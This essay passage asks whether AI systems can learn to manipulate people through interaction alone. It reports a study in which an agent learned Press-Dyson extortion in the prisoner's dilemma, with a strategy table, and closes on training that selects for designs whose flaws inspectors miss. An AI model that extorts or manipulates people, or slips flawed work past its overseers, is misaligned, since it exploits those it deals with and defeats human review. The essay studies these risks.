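An AI in use would receive replies, which can supply the evidence it lacks. Suppose a proposer wants to find the smallest share of $100 that a certain person will accept, and knows only that it is between $0 and $50. Without using any knowledge of human nature, the proposer can offer $25, which halves the range whether she accepts or refuses, and then keep offering the midpoint of the remaining range. Six offers narrow it to less than a dollar.

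This works only if her answers depend solely on the offer. Someone who has just received three insulting offers may refuse a fourth that she would have accepted at the start. A player can study an opponent in rock-paper-scissors without consequence, but in a pay dispute the other side notices and reacts. Anyone supervising would also see a newcomer's early mistakes.

Programs can learn to work out each other's behaviour in this way. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against simple programs, each with its own fixed chances of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which opponent they were facing. They learned to work out an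 unfamiliar program's habits during a match and switch to the best response.

The researchers then froze one of these adaptable agents and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned a form of extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier for this game, one extortionate strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

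| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, the extortioner's average gain above 1 point is three times the partner's. A partner who cares only about points does best by always cooperating, which earns the partner 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73. A partner who keeps adjusting to get more points will therefore drift toward always cooperating, which also gives the extortioner its highest score.

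The new agent in the experiment learned this kind of behaviour without human data or instructions to exploit anyone. It is the clearest example so far of a system learning to manipulate with no knowledge of people. But it practised over many matches on a single frozen partner whose only objective was points. When Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other, both gradually became more cooperative.

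People often resist extortion, even when resisting lowers their own earnings. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play repeatedly against programs, some extortionate and others generous. The extortioners earned more than their human partners, as the mathematics guarantees. But people punished them by refusing to cooperate fully, and the extortioners ended up with less than the generous programs. A reasoner who expected people to give in would have chosen the wrong strategy, but could have discovered this during the game by trying generosity and comparing its earnings.

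Other evidence of systems adapting to people comes from systems that had already learned from human data. The program that steered people's choices between two squares tracked each person's moves, but it had practised on a model of other people. Nobody seems to have tested whether a system with no human data could learn to influence people by dealing with them. Such a system would have more chances to learn than any human newcomer, because it could hold thousands of conversations at once and compare the results. It would still need tens of thousands of people to detect small differences between messages.

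Developers might also unintentionally train a system to get flawed designs past them. Suppose one reactor design in a hundred is sound, and inspectors catch 98 per cent of the unsound ones. Out of 10,000 designs, they would approve 100 sound ones and 198 unsound ones, so about two-thirds of the approved designs would be bad. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, describes a version of this in which developers reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again. This process tends to keep whichever version produces flaws the developers can't see, even if the system knows nothing about the developers. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than in a system that models its inspectors, because it acts only when the developers make a change. New inspectors for the final version would help, unless they missed the same flaws as the old ones.
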